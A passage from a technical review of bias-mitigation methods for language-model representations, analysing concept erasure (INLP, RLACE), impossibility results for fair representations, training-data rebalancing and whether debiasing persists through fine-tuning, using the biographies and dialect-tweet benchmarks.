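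$$0.8\,t_A + 0.2\,(t_A - k) = 0.2\,t_S + 0.8\,(t_S - k)$$

which simplifies to $t_A = t_S - 0.6k$. A classifier that is 75% accurate on balanced tweets has a $k$ of 0.5, so it would recognise happy AAE tweets 30 points less often than happy SAE ones. The original bias ran the other way. To answer "happy" equally often on tweets where AAE really is happier, the classifier has to be biased against "happy" for AAE.

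Two sets of results could reflect this kind of overcorrection. After FaRM, the method that Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi introduced, a probe predicted dialect with only 52.1% accuracy at 80% skew, but the RMS gap was still 0.14. Sentiment accuracy was 63.5%, for which the formula predicts a 16-point difference in "happy" answers, and the measured difference was 11 points. For the last stage of Obliviator, which had stopped narrowing the gap, the formula predicts 9 points and the measured difference was about 7. Alternatively, some of the original bias may have survived. The direction of the differences would settle the question, but the published scores don't give it.

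### Erasing within each class

Equalised odds would follow if erasure instead gave the vectors the same distribution for women and men within each profession. The argument about the region $R$ would then apply to each profession separately, so any classifier would have the same error rates for women and men in the same profession.

INLP approximates this by training each round's gender classifier on only one profession. With 300 rounds and 28 professions, each profession averages about 11 rounds, so some gender differences within professions can remain, especially nonlinear ones. This may be why INLP halved the gap on BERT's vectors but did not close it.

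Erasing gender within each profession also leaves gender information in the dataset as a whole. Vectors that contained only the profession would satisfy the condition but still have a leakage of 63%. Removing this information would also remove some information about profession. Designers therefore have to choose between erasing gender within each profession and erasing it across the whole dataset whenever professions differ in their share of women.

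Erasure within classes ties the representation to one task. The method needs that task's labels to determine which people to compare, and the result may not hold for other labels. Suppose the vectors contain only whether someone is a nurse or a surgeon, so they contain no gender information beyond the profession. The new task is to find people with high incomes. If 40% of the high-earning women and 90% of the high-earning men are surgeons, a classifier that selects all surgeons has a TPR gap of 50 percentage points.

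### The impossibility theorems

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation can be debiased once and then guaranteed fair for every purpose. Many researchers have hoped for such a guarantee. The proof assumes two groups, tasks with a yes-or-no answer, and a fixed correct answer for each person. It also uses a demanding standard that they call adversarial fairness, which requires every classifier that anyone could build on the representation to be fair, including one built to discriminate.

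Their theorem for demographic parity concerns changes in the population. If a classifier doesn't give everyone the same answer, some people in one group must get a "yes" and some in the other must get a "no". In a new population made up of only these people, everyone in the first group gets a "yes" and nobody in the second does. Any representation that allows such a classifier is therefore unfair for some population.

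The proof uses the least favourable new population possible, and the theorem doesn't show how much harm an ordinary change in population would do. The problem is still realistic, and the researchers give the example of university admissions, where applicants differ between universities, programmes and years. Vectors that are independent of gender among one year's applicants may not be independent of it among the next year's.

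Equalised odds can fail even if the population stays the same, because a new task brings new correct answers. For example, a classifier might answer yes for some people and no for others within each group. If the correct answers match its output for women and are the opposite for men, it is always right about women and always wrong about men. No one can rule out such a task without knowing which tasks people will use the representation for.

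Limiting the representation to two known tasks doesn't remove the problem. Suppose it allows perfect predictions for both, and the groups' base rates differ on at least one. Lechner and colleagues proved that it can't be adversarially fair, in the sense of equalised odds, for both tasks. The proof sorts people by their correct answers to the two tasks: yes to both, yes to only the first, yes to only the second, or no to both. A hostile user could answer either task with the perfect classifier for the other. For both of these misuses to satisfy equalised odds, the four kinds of people must occur in the same proportions in both groups, but then the base rates would be equal. (The theorem needs an exception for a second task that merely swaps "yes" and "no".)

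With the biographies, for example, someone could misuse a perfect classifier for nurses by using it to predict who is a surgeon. By Han and colleagues' counts, it would wrongly label as surgeons about 10% of the women who aren't surgeons, compared with under 1% of the men who aren't surgeons.

Nobody looking for surgeons would do this, so adversarial fairness is a much stronger requirement than the one the profession test measures. The test trains a classifier to be accurate. Lechner and colleagues treat such an "accuracy-driven" user separately from a malicious one, and the two-task theorem doesn't rule out equal error rates for that user, because a perfect classifier for surgeons recognises all of them, female and male. The theorem therefore doesn't predict a large gap on the biographies, though it does rule out the claim that vectors debiased for one task are safe for any use.

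### Guarantees for a fixed population

Lechner and colleagues accept that a designer can achieve demographic parity if the population is known and doesn't change. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) turned this into a procedure. The user chooses the largest acceptable difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, and an acceptable probability that the guarantee is wrong.

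1. Split the data in two and learn a representation from one part.
2. On the other part, compute an upper limit on the mutual information between the vectors and the group. Mutual information measures how much one reveals about the other, and it is zero if they are independent.
3. Release the representation only if this limit is low enough to keep the difference in predictions acceptable for every classifier. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

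The procedure tests only one representation, because if it tested many, one would eventually pass by chance. Its guarantee covers every downstream task on the same population, which is much more than a probe can establish. But it guarantees only demographic parity, so it doesn't limit the gap in true positive rates (TPR) between groups.

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli had already shown that, for some tasks, guarantees on error rates are possible too, as long as the population doesn't change. They present this as a complement to the impossibility results from the same year. Suppose the vectors have the same distribution in both groups and also determine the correct answer. Then the people whose correct answer is "yes" occupy a fixed region of the space, and women and men are spread over it in the same way, so any classifier, even a poor one, has equal true positive rates for both groups. The guarantee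 weakens gradually as the vectors become less independent of the group or less informative about the task. They proved that the upper limits on seven measures of unfairness grow linearly with both shortfalls.

The designer doesn't have to know the task in advance, but someone has to check that the representation predicts it well. The strongest form of the guarantee also requires equal base rates. If women and men hold a profession at different rates, vectors that determine the profession can't be independent of gender, so only the approximate guarantee applies to professions such as nurse and surgeon.

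### How a multiclass classifier can undo linear erasure

These guarantees require the vectors to be independent of the group, but methods such as INLP and RLACE are designed only to achieve linear guardedness. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that when the downstream classifier is also linear, what this weaker property guarantees depends on the number of classes.

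With two classes, linear guardedness is enough for approximate demographic parity. A linear sentiment classifier is also a possible probe, because its labels can be used to guess dialect. Suppose it labels 60% of AAE tweets and 40% of SAE tweets "happy". If the dialects are equally common, guessing "AAE" for every tweet labeled "happy" and "SAE" for the rest would be right 60% of the time. So if no linear classifier can predict dialect with more than 52% accuracy, the shares of AAE and SAE tweets labeled "happy" can differ by at most 4 points. This holds however strongly dialect and sentiment are linked in the data, as long as the dialects are balanced overall.

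With more classes, the guarantee can fail completely. An earlier example used four vectors from which a logistic regression can't learn gender. A linear classifier with four classes can give each of them its own label:

| Class | Score for vector $(x_1, x_2)$ | Highest for | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | $x_1 + x_2$ | (1, 1) | Woman |
| Surgeon | $x_1 - x_2$ | (1, −1) | Man |
| Dietitian | $-x_1 - x_2$ | (−1, −1) | Woman |
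| Rapper | $-x_1 + x_2$ | (−1, 1) | Man |

Choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step, even though each score is linear. The predicted profession now reveals the person's gender. If some of the women at (1, 1) were surgeons, the classifier would miss all of them while recognising the male surgeons at (1, −1).

The original INLP paper argued that a final linear layer trained on guarded vectors can't take gender into account. The later paper, which shares two authors with the original (Ravfogel and Goldberg), says this reasoning has a key flaw when there are more than two classes.

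The researchers then applied RLACE to BERT's vectors of the biographies. Afterwards, their linear classifiers guessed gender no more than 2% better than the majority baseline. But when they trained a classifier to reveal gender through its choice of label, using labels that were not professions, four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all the gender information. In a separate experiment on 15 pairs of professions, ordinary profession classifiers revealed much less about gender than classifiers trained to reveal it. The experiments show that a multiclass classifier can undo linear erasure, but they don't measure how much an ordinary classifier with all 28 professions does so. For the tweets, which have only two classes, the theory rules out recovering the erased attribute in this way.

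### Is the TPR gap the wrong target?

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi argue that the TPR gap is a poor indicator of fairness when the label and the protected attribute are correlated, because debiasing then also hurts task performance. Saillenfest and Lemberger make the same argument, and both papers also report demographic parity. On the biographies, for example, FaRM roughly halved the gap but also lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

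The objection is right that such a drop in the gap is not a clear success, but wrong about which part of the experiment is at fault. A perfect classifier has no TPR gap, however unevenly women and men are distributed across professions. The fine-tuned BERT from the same paper has an RMS gap of only 0.001, but it is far from demographic parity. A strong correlation between gender and profession therefore puts accuracy in conflict with erasing gender and with demographic parity, but not with equal true positive rates.

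The objection is stronger when the TPR gap is used to compare methods. An erasure method that doesn't use profession labels is designed to make the vectors independent of the attribute, so the TPR gap tests it on a condition it wasn't designed to meet. Demographic parity is a better test of whether the method worked as intended. The TPR gap is still more relevant to someone using the vectors to search for surgeons, because it shows whether the search misses surgeons from one group more often than those from another.

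## How the training data and the encoder change the result

In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, INLP came last of eight debiasing methods on the standard skewed tweets and first on a set of Facebook posts. Han and colleagues wanted to find out how much such rankings depend on the data, so they kept each test set fixed and varied the mix of classes and groups in the training set.

### Varying the training mix with one number

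Two of the eight methods change the training data. Down-sampling drops texts until both groups are equally common in every class, and reweighting keeps all texts but gives more weight to rare combinations of class and group. INLP edits the vectors after training. The other five change the training itself: adversarial training with one adversary, adversarial training with several, FairBatch, EO-CLA and EO-GLB. EO-CLA penalises differences in loss between groups within a class. EO-GLB compares the loss for each combination of class and group with the overall average, so it also corrects for unequal class sizes. All eight worked on frozen encoders.

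A dataset with 28 professions and two genders has 56 combinations, far too many to vary one by one. Han and colleagues therefore used a single number, $\alpha$, to move from the original mix $P$ towards a balanced mix $Q$ and beyond it:

$$P'(y,z) = (1-\alpha)\,P(y,z) + \alpha\,Q(y,z)$$

Here $y$ is the class and $z$ the group. Under "conditional balance", $Q$ has as many women as men in each profession, and each profession keeps its size. In the original data ($\alpha = 0$), about 90% of nurses are women. The share falls to 50% at $\alpha = 1$ and to about 10% (2 × 50% − 90%) at $\alpha = 2$. With two groups, $\alpha = 2$ always swaps their shares, so surgeons, who are mostly men in the original data, become mostly women. Under "joint balance", all 56 combinations of profession and gender are equally common at $\alpha = 1$, so the professions also become equal in size.

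### Four experiments on tweets

For the tweets, the researchers varied the skew (the share of happy tweets written in AAE and of sad tweets written in SAE) and the overall share of happy tweets.

| Training tweets | Best methods | Methods that suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Half happy, skew from 20% to 80% | Nearly all alike | INLP |
| No skew, 20% to 80% happy | Reweighting, EO-GLB | Most others lose accuracy |
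| 90% happy, skew from 10% to 90% | Reweighting, EO-GLB | INLP, both adversarial methods, FairBatch and EO-CLA vary in fairness |
| Skew of 90%, 10% to 90% happy | Reweighting, EO-GLB | Most others lose accuracy |

In the first experiment, the untreated classifier's accuracy and fairness varied greatly with the skew, but the results for seven of the eight methods hardly changed. This is partly because the researchers chose each method's settings using development tweets with no skew, where they could see immediately whether a setting had removed the skew's effect. A developer with only skewed data could not make the same check.

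Unequal classes did little harm to fairness when there was no skew. The RMS gap stayed between roughly 0.10 and 0.18 for every method, including no treatment. Accuracy did fall, but reweighting and EO-GLB had an advantage because they train the classifier as if the classes were equal, and the test tweets are always half happy and half sad.

The same correction can lower accuracy substantially when the classes in the test data are unequal in size. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, reweighted the biographies so that all 56 combinations of profession and gender counted equally. The RMS gap fell from 16.0 to 7.4 points, but accuracy on the natural mix of professions fell from 82.3% to 74.7%. The ranking on the tweets therefore depends on the mix of the test data as well as that of the training data.

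### Why balanced tweets are not the fairest

Han and colleagues' classifier without debiasing was fairer when 40% of the happy tweets were in AAE than when 50% were. They take this as evidence that unequal counts are not the only source of bias. According to *Balancing out Bias*, a general reason is that groups use language differently, so a classifier that ignores those differences can treat the groups unequally even after training on equal numbers from each.

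On the tweets, a small opposite skew probably cancels the classifier's existing tendency to answer "happy" more often for AAE. In Akbari and colleagues' figures, that tendency grew from 10.8 points with no skew to 22.7 at 60%. If an equal step in the other direction reduces it by the same amount, it would be close to zero (about −1 point) at 40%. Only the difference in accuracy between the dialects would remain, and the RMS gap would fall from about 0.14 to 0.08.

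A 50/50 split is therefore not neutral for every encoder. Another encoder might be fairest at 50% or 60%, and nobody can determine the right percentage from the counts.

### Twenty-eight professions and nearly empty groups

The fairness ranking of the methods changed again on the biographies. When Han and colleagues varied only the gender mix within professions, the two adversarial methods were the fairest. Their adversaries don't use the profession, so having 28 classes doesn't make debiasing harder for these methods. FairBatch, EO-CLA and EO-GLB have to adjust the training separately for each class, which is harder with many classes. EO-GLB was less fair than EO-CLA here because it also corrected for the sizes of the professions. INLP was again the only debiasing method whose fairness varied much with the gender mix.

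Down-sampling did worst on accuracy because it discards so much data. In *Balancing out Bias*, balancing gender within professions cut the training set from 257,000 biographies to 37,000. The cut was this large because only 183 of the 2,567 dietitians are men. A balanced group of dietitians therefore has 366 people, or 14% of the original, and every other profession has to shrink to 14% to keep the professions in proportion. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points and the gap by 6.3. Making all 56 combinations of profession and gender equal in size leaves only 88 people in each, the number of female rappers, and about 5,000 biographies in total. Accuracy then fell to 66.1%.

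Fairness improved under joint balance as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, but accuracy did not. When $\alpha$ rose above 1, the untreated classifier became much less fair and accuracy dropped sharply. EO-GLB did best when both professions and genders were unbalanced.

Accuracy drops so far because high values of $\alpha$ can remove whole professions from the training set. Beyond $\alpha = 1$, the formula can give negative shares, which the researchers replaced with zero. By their published counts, this removes every professor and physician at $\alpha = 1.75$. Those two professions make up 40% of the test set, so no classifier trained on that mix could be more than about 60% accurate. The far end of the scale is a severe stress test that doesn't resemble any plausible dataset.

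FairBatch produced no results at 1.75 and 2 because it stopped with an error when a batch of training texts contained no examples from a required group. Down-sampling also fails if one combination is empty, because the balanced training set is then empty too.

Reweighting still runs, but it can give a few people very large weights. With the full training set and joint balance, one female rapper counts as much as 479 male professors. Adversarial training has a related weakness. An adversary that has seen few examples of a group models that group poorly, so the main network hides the wrong information. A second protected attribute makes all these problems worse, because each binary attribute doubles the number of groups.

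The mix of training data can determine whether a method helps or harms. Gate gives the network the group label as an input. In *Balancing out Bias*, with the training data unchanged, Gate raised the gap on the skewed tweets from 31.0 to 65.2 points because the label was a good clue to the answer. Combined with balanced training, it lowered the gap to 13.8 points.

### Predicting a number instead of a class

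Han and colleagues also tried a regression task, in which the model predicts a number. They used 2,883 Facebook posts that two trained annotators had rated from 1 to 9 for valence, meaning how positive the feeling is. The protected attribute is the author's gender. Regression has no true positive rates, so they computed the correlation between predicted and actual ratings separately for women and men, and used the difference as the gap. For methods that need classes, they grouped the ratings into four equal-sized bins.

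| Method | Correlation with ratings | Difference between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.634 | 0.148 |
| INLP | 0.705 | 0.115 |
| Adversarial, one adversary | 0.694 | 0.142 |
| FairBatch | 0.683 | 0.148 |
| EO-GLB | 0.654 | 0.150 |
| Reweighting | 0.637 | 0.153 |

INLP did best on both measures. Han and colleagues suggest that a linear method suits such a small dataset, while the deeper methods overfit. They conclude that existing methods can substantially improve fairness in regression, but almost all the evidence for this comes from INLP. The other methods made the predictions more accurate but changed the gender difference by less than a point.

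INLP's lead in fairness is also uncertain. The researchers report five-fold cross-validation, which tests on a different fifth of the posts each time. Each fifth contains about 290 posts by each gender, so the difference between two correlations varies by about 5 points through chance alone, which is more than INLP's improvement of 3.4 points. Its reported spread is exactly zero, which is very unlikely across five different test sets, so the figure may come from a single split.

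The same posts also have ratings for arousal, or how intense the feeling is. On these ratings, INLP was the least fair method by difference in correlation (0.09, against 0.06 untreated) but the fairest by difference in average error (0.03, against 0.08). However, the margins of error on the correlations are wide enough to cover the whole range.

INLP's results also vary between papers on the tweets. In *Balancing out Bias*, it left the gap at 33.8 points, no better than the 31.0 without debiasing. In the systematic evaluation a year later, it cut the gap from 39.2 to 18.0. *Balancing out Bias* acknowledges that INLP does better with more tuning, so its ranking depends on how much it is tuned as well as on the data.

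### Choosing the encoder and how to read it

BERT computes a vector for each token (a word or part of one) and a vector, called the CLS vector, for a marker at the start of the text. Studies of the biographies often use the CLS vector to represent the whole text. *Balancing out Bias* reports that averaging the token vectors instead raised accuracy by 1.4 points and narrowed the gap by 2.4 points, without any debiasing. INLP narrowed the gap by less, 1.3 points, in Mogharabin and colleagues' comparison.

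The gain may not come entirely from averaging. It exactly matches the difference between the paper's own untreated classifier and the one Ravfogel and colleagues published (80.9% accuracy and a gap of 18.4 points). If that was the comparison, other differences in training could account for some of the gain. Either way, a paper that changes how it extracts vectors from the encoder and also adds a debiasing method needs an untreated baseline that uses the same kind of vector as the debiased classifier.

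A much larger encoder doesn't necessarily give a smaller gap. In Akbari and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek's gap before debiasing was almost the same as BERT's. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* asked Llama-3.1 for the profession directly and found a larger RMS gap of 28.5 points, which five existing debiasing methods moved to between 25.9 and 30.4. The comparison with the encoders is rough, because Llama-3.1 wasn't trained on the profession labels and was tested on a reduced dataset, where chance inflates the gap more.

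### Does debiasing survive fine-tuning?

A frozen encoder keeps the changes that debiasing made to it. Developers often fine-tune the encoder on their own task instead, which changes its weights again. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether bias in a language model carries over to classifiers built from it. They altered RoBERTa in several ways, fine-tuned each version on scrubbed biographies, and compared its bias with that of the unaltered model.

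Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how much more strongly RoBERTa associated each profession with "she" than with "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse". After it, they measured the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates for each profession. The table gives the correlation between each altered model's bias and the original model's across the 28 professions.

| Alteration | Bias before fine-tuning | Bias after fine-tuning |
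|---|---|---|
| No pre-training (random weights) | −0.08 | 0.93 |
| Gaussian noise in the word vectors | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Uniform noise in the word vectors | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| SentDebias at 50 times normal strength | 0.87 | 0.96 |

SentDebias removes a gender subspace from the vectors by projection. A model trained only on the biographies, with no pre-training, still ended up with almost the same pattern of bias as a model pre-trained on a huge collection of text.

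These correlations show that the pattern across professions survived, but they don't measure whether the gaps stayed the same size. With SentDebias, the gaps also stayed about the same size. At every strength, the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one.

Steed and colleagues then used regression to compare the effects of the model's bias before fine-tuning and bias in the fine-tuning data. Lowering the pronoun score by 0.3, about as much as SentDebias did for nurses, was associated with a 0.5% increase in the ratio of true positive rates. Raising women's share of a profession in the fine-tuning data by 10 percentage points was associated with a 6.5% increase. On a toxicity task, the model's earlier bias mattered more than it did for professions, but still less than the fine-tuning data.

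In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) criticise the use of the pronoun score with SentDebias. They argue that SentDebias neutralises the pronouns rather than the stereotyped words, so the score falls even if the stereotypes remain. In their test on BERT-large, a simple classifier still correctly identified words as stereotypically male or female 76% of the time after SentDebias, compared with 78% before. Steed and colleagues' SentDebias result may therefore show only that weak debiasing has little effect. This objection doesn't apply to the model without pre-training, which had no earlier bias to pass on.

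Tokpo and colleagues tested three treatments before fine-tuning, alone and combined with changes to the biographies. They used the seven professions with the largest share of women and the seven with the largest share of men. Context-debias retrains the model so that stereotyped words become unrelated to gendered ones. Counterfactual pre-training shows the model extra text with the genders swapped. These are the differences in true positive rate for BERT-large:

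| Treatment before fine-tuning | Original biographies | Gender words deleted | Gender-swapped copies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.135 | 0.125 | 0.122 |
| Context-debias | 0.140 | 0.117 | 0.122 |
| Counterfactual pre-training | 0.132 | 0.123 | 0.116 |
| SentDebias | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.121 |

None of the three did much alone. Combining counterfactual pre-training with gender-swapped biographies gave the smallest gap, 14% below the untreated model's. With ALBERT-large, another encoder, the same combination lowered the gap by 17%. Tokpo and colleagues call the effect of changing the biographies significant, but the reported margins are 0.01 to 0.03, about as large as the improvements. A small real effect is still likely, because the gap fell by a similar amount with both encoders.

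After SentDebias, the classifier almost stopped reacting to explicit gender words. Swapping the gender words in a test biography changed the predicted probability by an average of 5.1 points in the untreated model and 0.7 points after SentDebias. But the classifier's gap was practically the same as before, so most of it must come from other differences between women's and men's biographies.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of Steed and colleagues' experiment with BERT and also found that altering the model before fine-tuning did little to reduce bias. They then took biographies that had already lost their pronouns and deleted the 75 words whose BERT vectors were closest to those of "he" and "she". In the pre-trained model, bias fell for every profession. The results are mostly in plots, so the size of the drop is hard to judge,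 but they show that deleting a longer list of words can reduce bias that remains after the standard scrubbing.

### Where the studies disagree

The results conflict most directly on whether balancing the fine-tuning data reduces bias. Steed and colleagues found that although women's share of a profession predicts the bias well, equalising the genders in each profession hardly changed the pattern (a correlation of 0.94 with the original). Baksi and colleagues found the same. But Orgad and colleagues, who also fine-tuned RoBERTa, cut the sum of the TPR gaps by a third with balanced biographies. So whether the encoder was frozen or fine-tuned cannot by itself explain the difference.

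The text is a more likely cause. Steed and colleagues and Baksi and colleagues balanced scrubbed biographies, while Orgad and colleagues treated scrubbing and balancing as separate interventions. Balancing makes pronouns, a very strong clue, useless to the classifier, so it has less to gain when scrubbing has already removed them. This is only part of the explanation, because deleting 75 more words helped where balancing had not, which suggests that the classifier was still using some clues to gender. Balancing both scrubbed and unscrubbed biographies in one experiment would show whether the text is the cause.

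Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, are more hopeful about debiasing early. They fine-tuned a model on one task with a debiasing objective, then replaced its classification layer and fine-tuned the whole model on another task without further debiasing. They found the approach promising across four kinds of task, including profession prediction, though challenges remained. Steed and colleagues consider these findings compatible with their own. Their results suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite bias from pre-training, and Jin's debiasing is itself a round of fine-tuning. A projection applied to word vectors changes much less of the model.

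Newer work studies models that developers adapt with a prompt instead of changing the weights. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured how differently Llama, Falcon and Mistral models link occupations to male and female pronouns, with and without a task prompt. The correlation between the two across occupations was at least 0.94, and they conclude that bias transfers. But with Llama 3 70B, the average size of the bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the prompt contained no examples. The correlation can therefore be strong even when the bias shrinks substantially, which is a reason for every study of this kind to report the size of the gaps.

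The fine-tuning data may also explain less in large models. Gadhia (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed OLMo 3, an open language model, through the training stages after pre-training. When prompts stated a person's gender, these stages made stories about men more varied but had a smaller effect on stories about women. The fine-tuning texts contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, a difference too small to account for the effects.

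*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) claims that fine-tuned versions of a debiased model will be essentially unbiased too. Its experiment took the weight changes that debias a base Llama or Mistral model and added them to a version that had already been fine-tuned. The changes also worked there, which shows that the two versions store the bias in similar ways. Supporting the claim would require debiasing the base model first and fine-tuning it afterwards. Steed and colleagues found that debiasing made little difference when done in that order.

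## Whether a gain on one task carries over to another

Lechner and colleagues proved that no representation can be fair for every possible task, but most developers care about only a few tasks. Experiments can test whether debiasing that helps on one of these tasks also helps on the others, and two results give reason for doubt. INLP ranked last on the skewed tweets and first on Facebook posts. The compression score predicted a retrained classifier's gaps fairly well on the biographies, but not when Orgad and Belinkov computed it on other sentences.

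Some studies compare an intrinsic score with bias on a task across many models. Others debias a model and then measure its bias on several tasks. If the intrinsic score always rose and fell with bias on tasks, a developer could lower that score once and expect less bias on every task.

### Word associations, pronouns and hate speech

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared WEAT, the word association score, with bias on two tasks. The first was coreference resolution, which means working out which person a pronoun refers to. They tested this on the WinoBias sentences. In one, a physician hires a secretary because "he" was overwhelmed with clients, and a second version uses "she." A biased program does better when the pronoun fits the stereotype. The second task was hate speech detection, where they compared a classifier's results on tweets aimed at men and at women. They repeated this in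 Spanish, where they also looked at hate speech against migrants.

They trained word vectors with two algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and raised or lowered the bias in one of two ways. The first was to drop certain sentences from the training text. Removing sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" lowers the bias, and removing the same sentences with "he" raises it. The second was to move the finished vectors, for example by pulling "he" and "housekeeper" closer together or pushing them apart. After each change they computed WEAT, trained the application on the frozen vectors, and measured the gaps in precision and in recall (also called the true positive rate).

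WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the coreference gaps for word2vec but none for fastText. For English hate speech there was no overall correlation, but for recall the correlation was positive when the researchers had moved the finished vectors and negative when they had changed the training text. The Spanish results showed no positive correlation except in one small subset of the migrant data.

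The choice of algorithm could even reverse the bias. Before any modification, the classifier's precision with fastText vectors was 10 points higher on hate speech against men than against women. With word2vec vectors trained on the same tweets, it was 4 points lower.

### Measuring the same bias twice

A missing correlation is less surprising if the two scores measure different biases. One WEAT list compares mathematics with art, while WinoBias is about professions, and the vector for "algebra" could be close to "he" even if the vector for "physician" is not. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) therefore takes the words for the intrinsic score from the task's own data. For coreference, these were the stereotypically male and female jobs in WinoBias, plus "he", "him", "she" and "her".

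For hate speech, they looked for words typical of hateful tweets or of one group. If $\theta_{l,w}$ is the share of word $w$ among all words in tweets with label $l$, and $\mu_l$ is the share of tweets with that label, the word's score is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(l,w) = \log_2 \frac{\theta_{l,w}}{\sum_{l'} \mu_{l'}\,\theta_{l',w}}$$

A word that is twice as common in hateful tweets as in tweets overall scores 1. The researchers picked suitable words by hand from those with the highest scores. They also compared hate speech detection on tweets that sounded white with detection on tweets that sounded African American. To tell the two groups apart, they used the dialect model from Blodgett and colleagues that supplied Moji's labels.

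Each correlation in the table is calculated across 45 versions of the vectors with different amounts of bias. To compute RNSB, another intrinsic score, researchers train a small classifier to separate two sets of words, such as hateful and harmless ones, and measure how differently it rates the words for two groups.

| Task | Words used for the intrinsic score | Correlation with WEAT | Correlation with RNSB |
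|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | Standard WEAT lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.21 to 0.11 |
| Coreference | Taken from the task | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.56 to 0.67 |
| Hate speech, by gender of target | Taken from the task | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.17 to 0.26 |
| Hate speech, by dialect | Taken from the task | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.15 to 0.29 |

The mismatch seems to explain the weak results for coreference, but matching the words did little for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because the two tasks are different. WinoBias tests whether a program links a job word to a pronoun, which is close to what WEAT measures, but a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful.

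The high correlations for coreference should also be read with caution. When the researchers switched to measuring bias with the WinoBias words, they also began raising and lowering it with an expanded list of those words. The result therefore shows that pushing "nurse" towards or away from "she" changes both the WEAT score and the program's decisions about nurses, but not that the two would move together under a debiasing method that works without such a list. At a WEAT score of zero, the program still did about 10 points better on the stereotypical sentences.

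### Comparing whole language models

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison with 19 released language models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. For each model, they calculated how much each score varied between groups, such as Asian, Black and white people. If two scores correlate positively, models that treat groups alike on one tend to do so on the other.

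One study compared two intrinsic scores for sentiment and toxicity with two toxicity classification tasks and with the toxicity and sentiment of text the models wrote. One score extends WEAT to vectors of words in context, and the other measures how much naming a group raises the probability of, for example, an unpleasant word. The 24 correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73.

Adapting an intrinsic score to predict one kind of bias can make it worse at predicting a closely related kind. When the researchers replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in the WEAT-style score with toxic and harmless ones, its correlation with the toxicity of generated text about gender rose from 0.21 to 0.91. But for race, the same change lowered its correlation with the sentiment of generated text from 0.67 to −0.18.

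These correlations are uncertain. Only 12 of the 19 models were suitable for generating text, and a correlation across 12 models must be stronger than about ±0.58 to be statistically significant. The bias scores for generated text also depend on settings unrelated to the model's training. In a small test with GPT-2, making the choice of words more random raised the share of outputs that a classifier rated negative from 4.6% to 15.6%. Katô and Miyao also point out that nobody had debiased any of the 19 models. The models differ in size and training data, so the results are weak evidence of what happens when a method lowers the bias of one model.

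Delobelle and colleagues compared intrinsic scores with gaps on the biographies for five fine-tuned models. Most of the correlations were negative. They say they expected this because a higher score on the biographies means more bias, but that explains a negative correlation only when a lower intrinsic score means more bias. A variant of WEAT correlated strongly with the biographies, and CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences, correlated less strongly. With five models, however, a correlation between −0.88 and 0.88 could easily be chance.

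Intrinsic bias scores can change with the wording of the test sentence. To get a vector for a word from BERT, researchers often put the word into a sentence meant to add no meaning, such as "There is the nurse" or "The nurse is there." In one study, bias scores from these two templates had a slightly negative correlation when they were based on the vector for the whole sentence. A score that changes this much with word order is unlikely to predict errors on another task. Scores based on the vector of the word itself were more consistent.

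### One debiased model on several tasks

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Tuning Pushes Farther, Contrastive Learning Pulls Closer*, published scores for the same debiasing methods on the biographies and on an inference task. The inference task pairs a sentence that names an occupation with one that names a gender. For example, "The doctor bought a coat" neither implies nor contradicts "The woman bought a coat", so the correct answer is "neutral", and a fair model gives it a probability close to 1. The association score in the table extends WEAT to whole sentences, and 0 means no association.

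| BERT model | Association score | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: RMS gap | Inference: probability of "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.621 | 84.1% | 0.144 | 0.799 |
| SentDebias | 0.436 | 83.6% | 0.144 | 0.793 |
| FairFil | 0.471 | 83.2% | 0.142 | 0.829 |
| MABEL | 0.499 | 84.9% | 0.132 | 0.900 |
| CCPA | 0.249 | 85.7% | 0.121 | 0.883 |

SentDebias lowered the association score by 30% but did not change the RMS gap. MABEL reduced the association score less than SentDebias or FairFil did, but it performed better than both on the two tasks.

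The results on the two tasks agree with each other much better. The methods rank in the same order on both, except that the top two, MABEL and CCPA (Li and colleagues' own method), swap places. Li and colleagues attribute MABEL's lead on inference to its training, which used inference data. The size of the improvement doesn't carry over. MABEL halved the untreated model's shortfall on inference, from 0.201 to 0.100, but reduced its RMS gap on the biographies by only 8%.

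In these tests, each method altered BERT before it was trained on a task. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* instead debiased a model while training it on the first of two tasks. The table compares this with training directly on the second task and with training on the first task without debiasing before training on the second.

| First task → second task | Bias score on the second task | Direct training | Via first task, not debiased | Via first task, debiased |
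|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Gab → on Stormfront | False alarm differences (lower is better) | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
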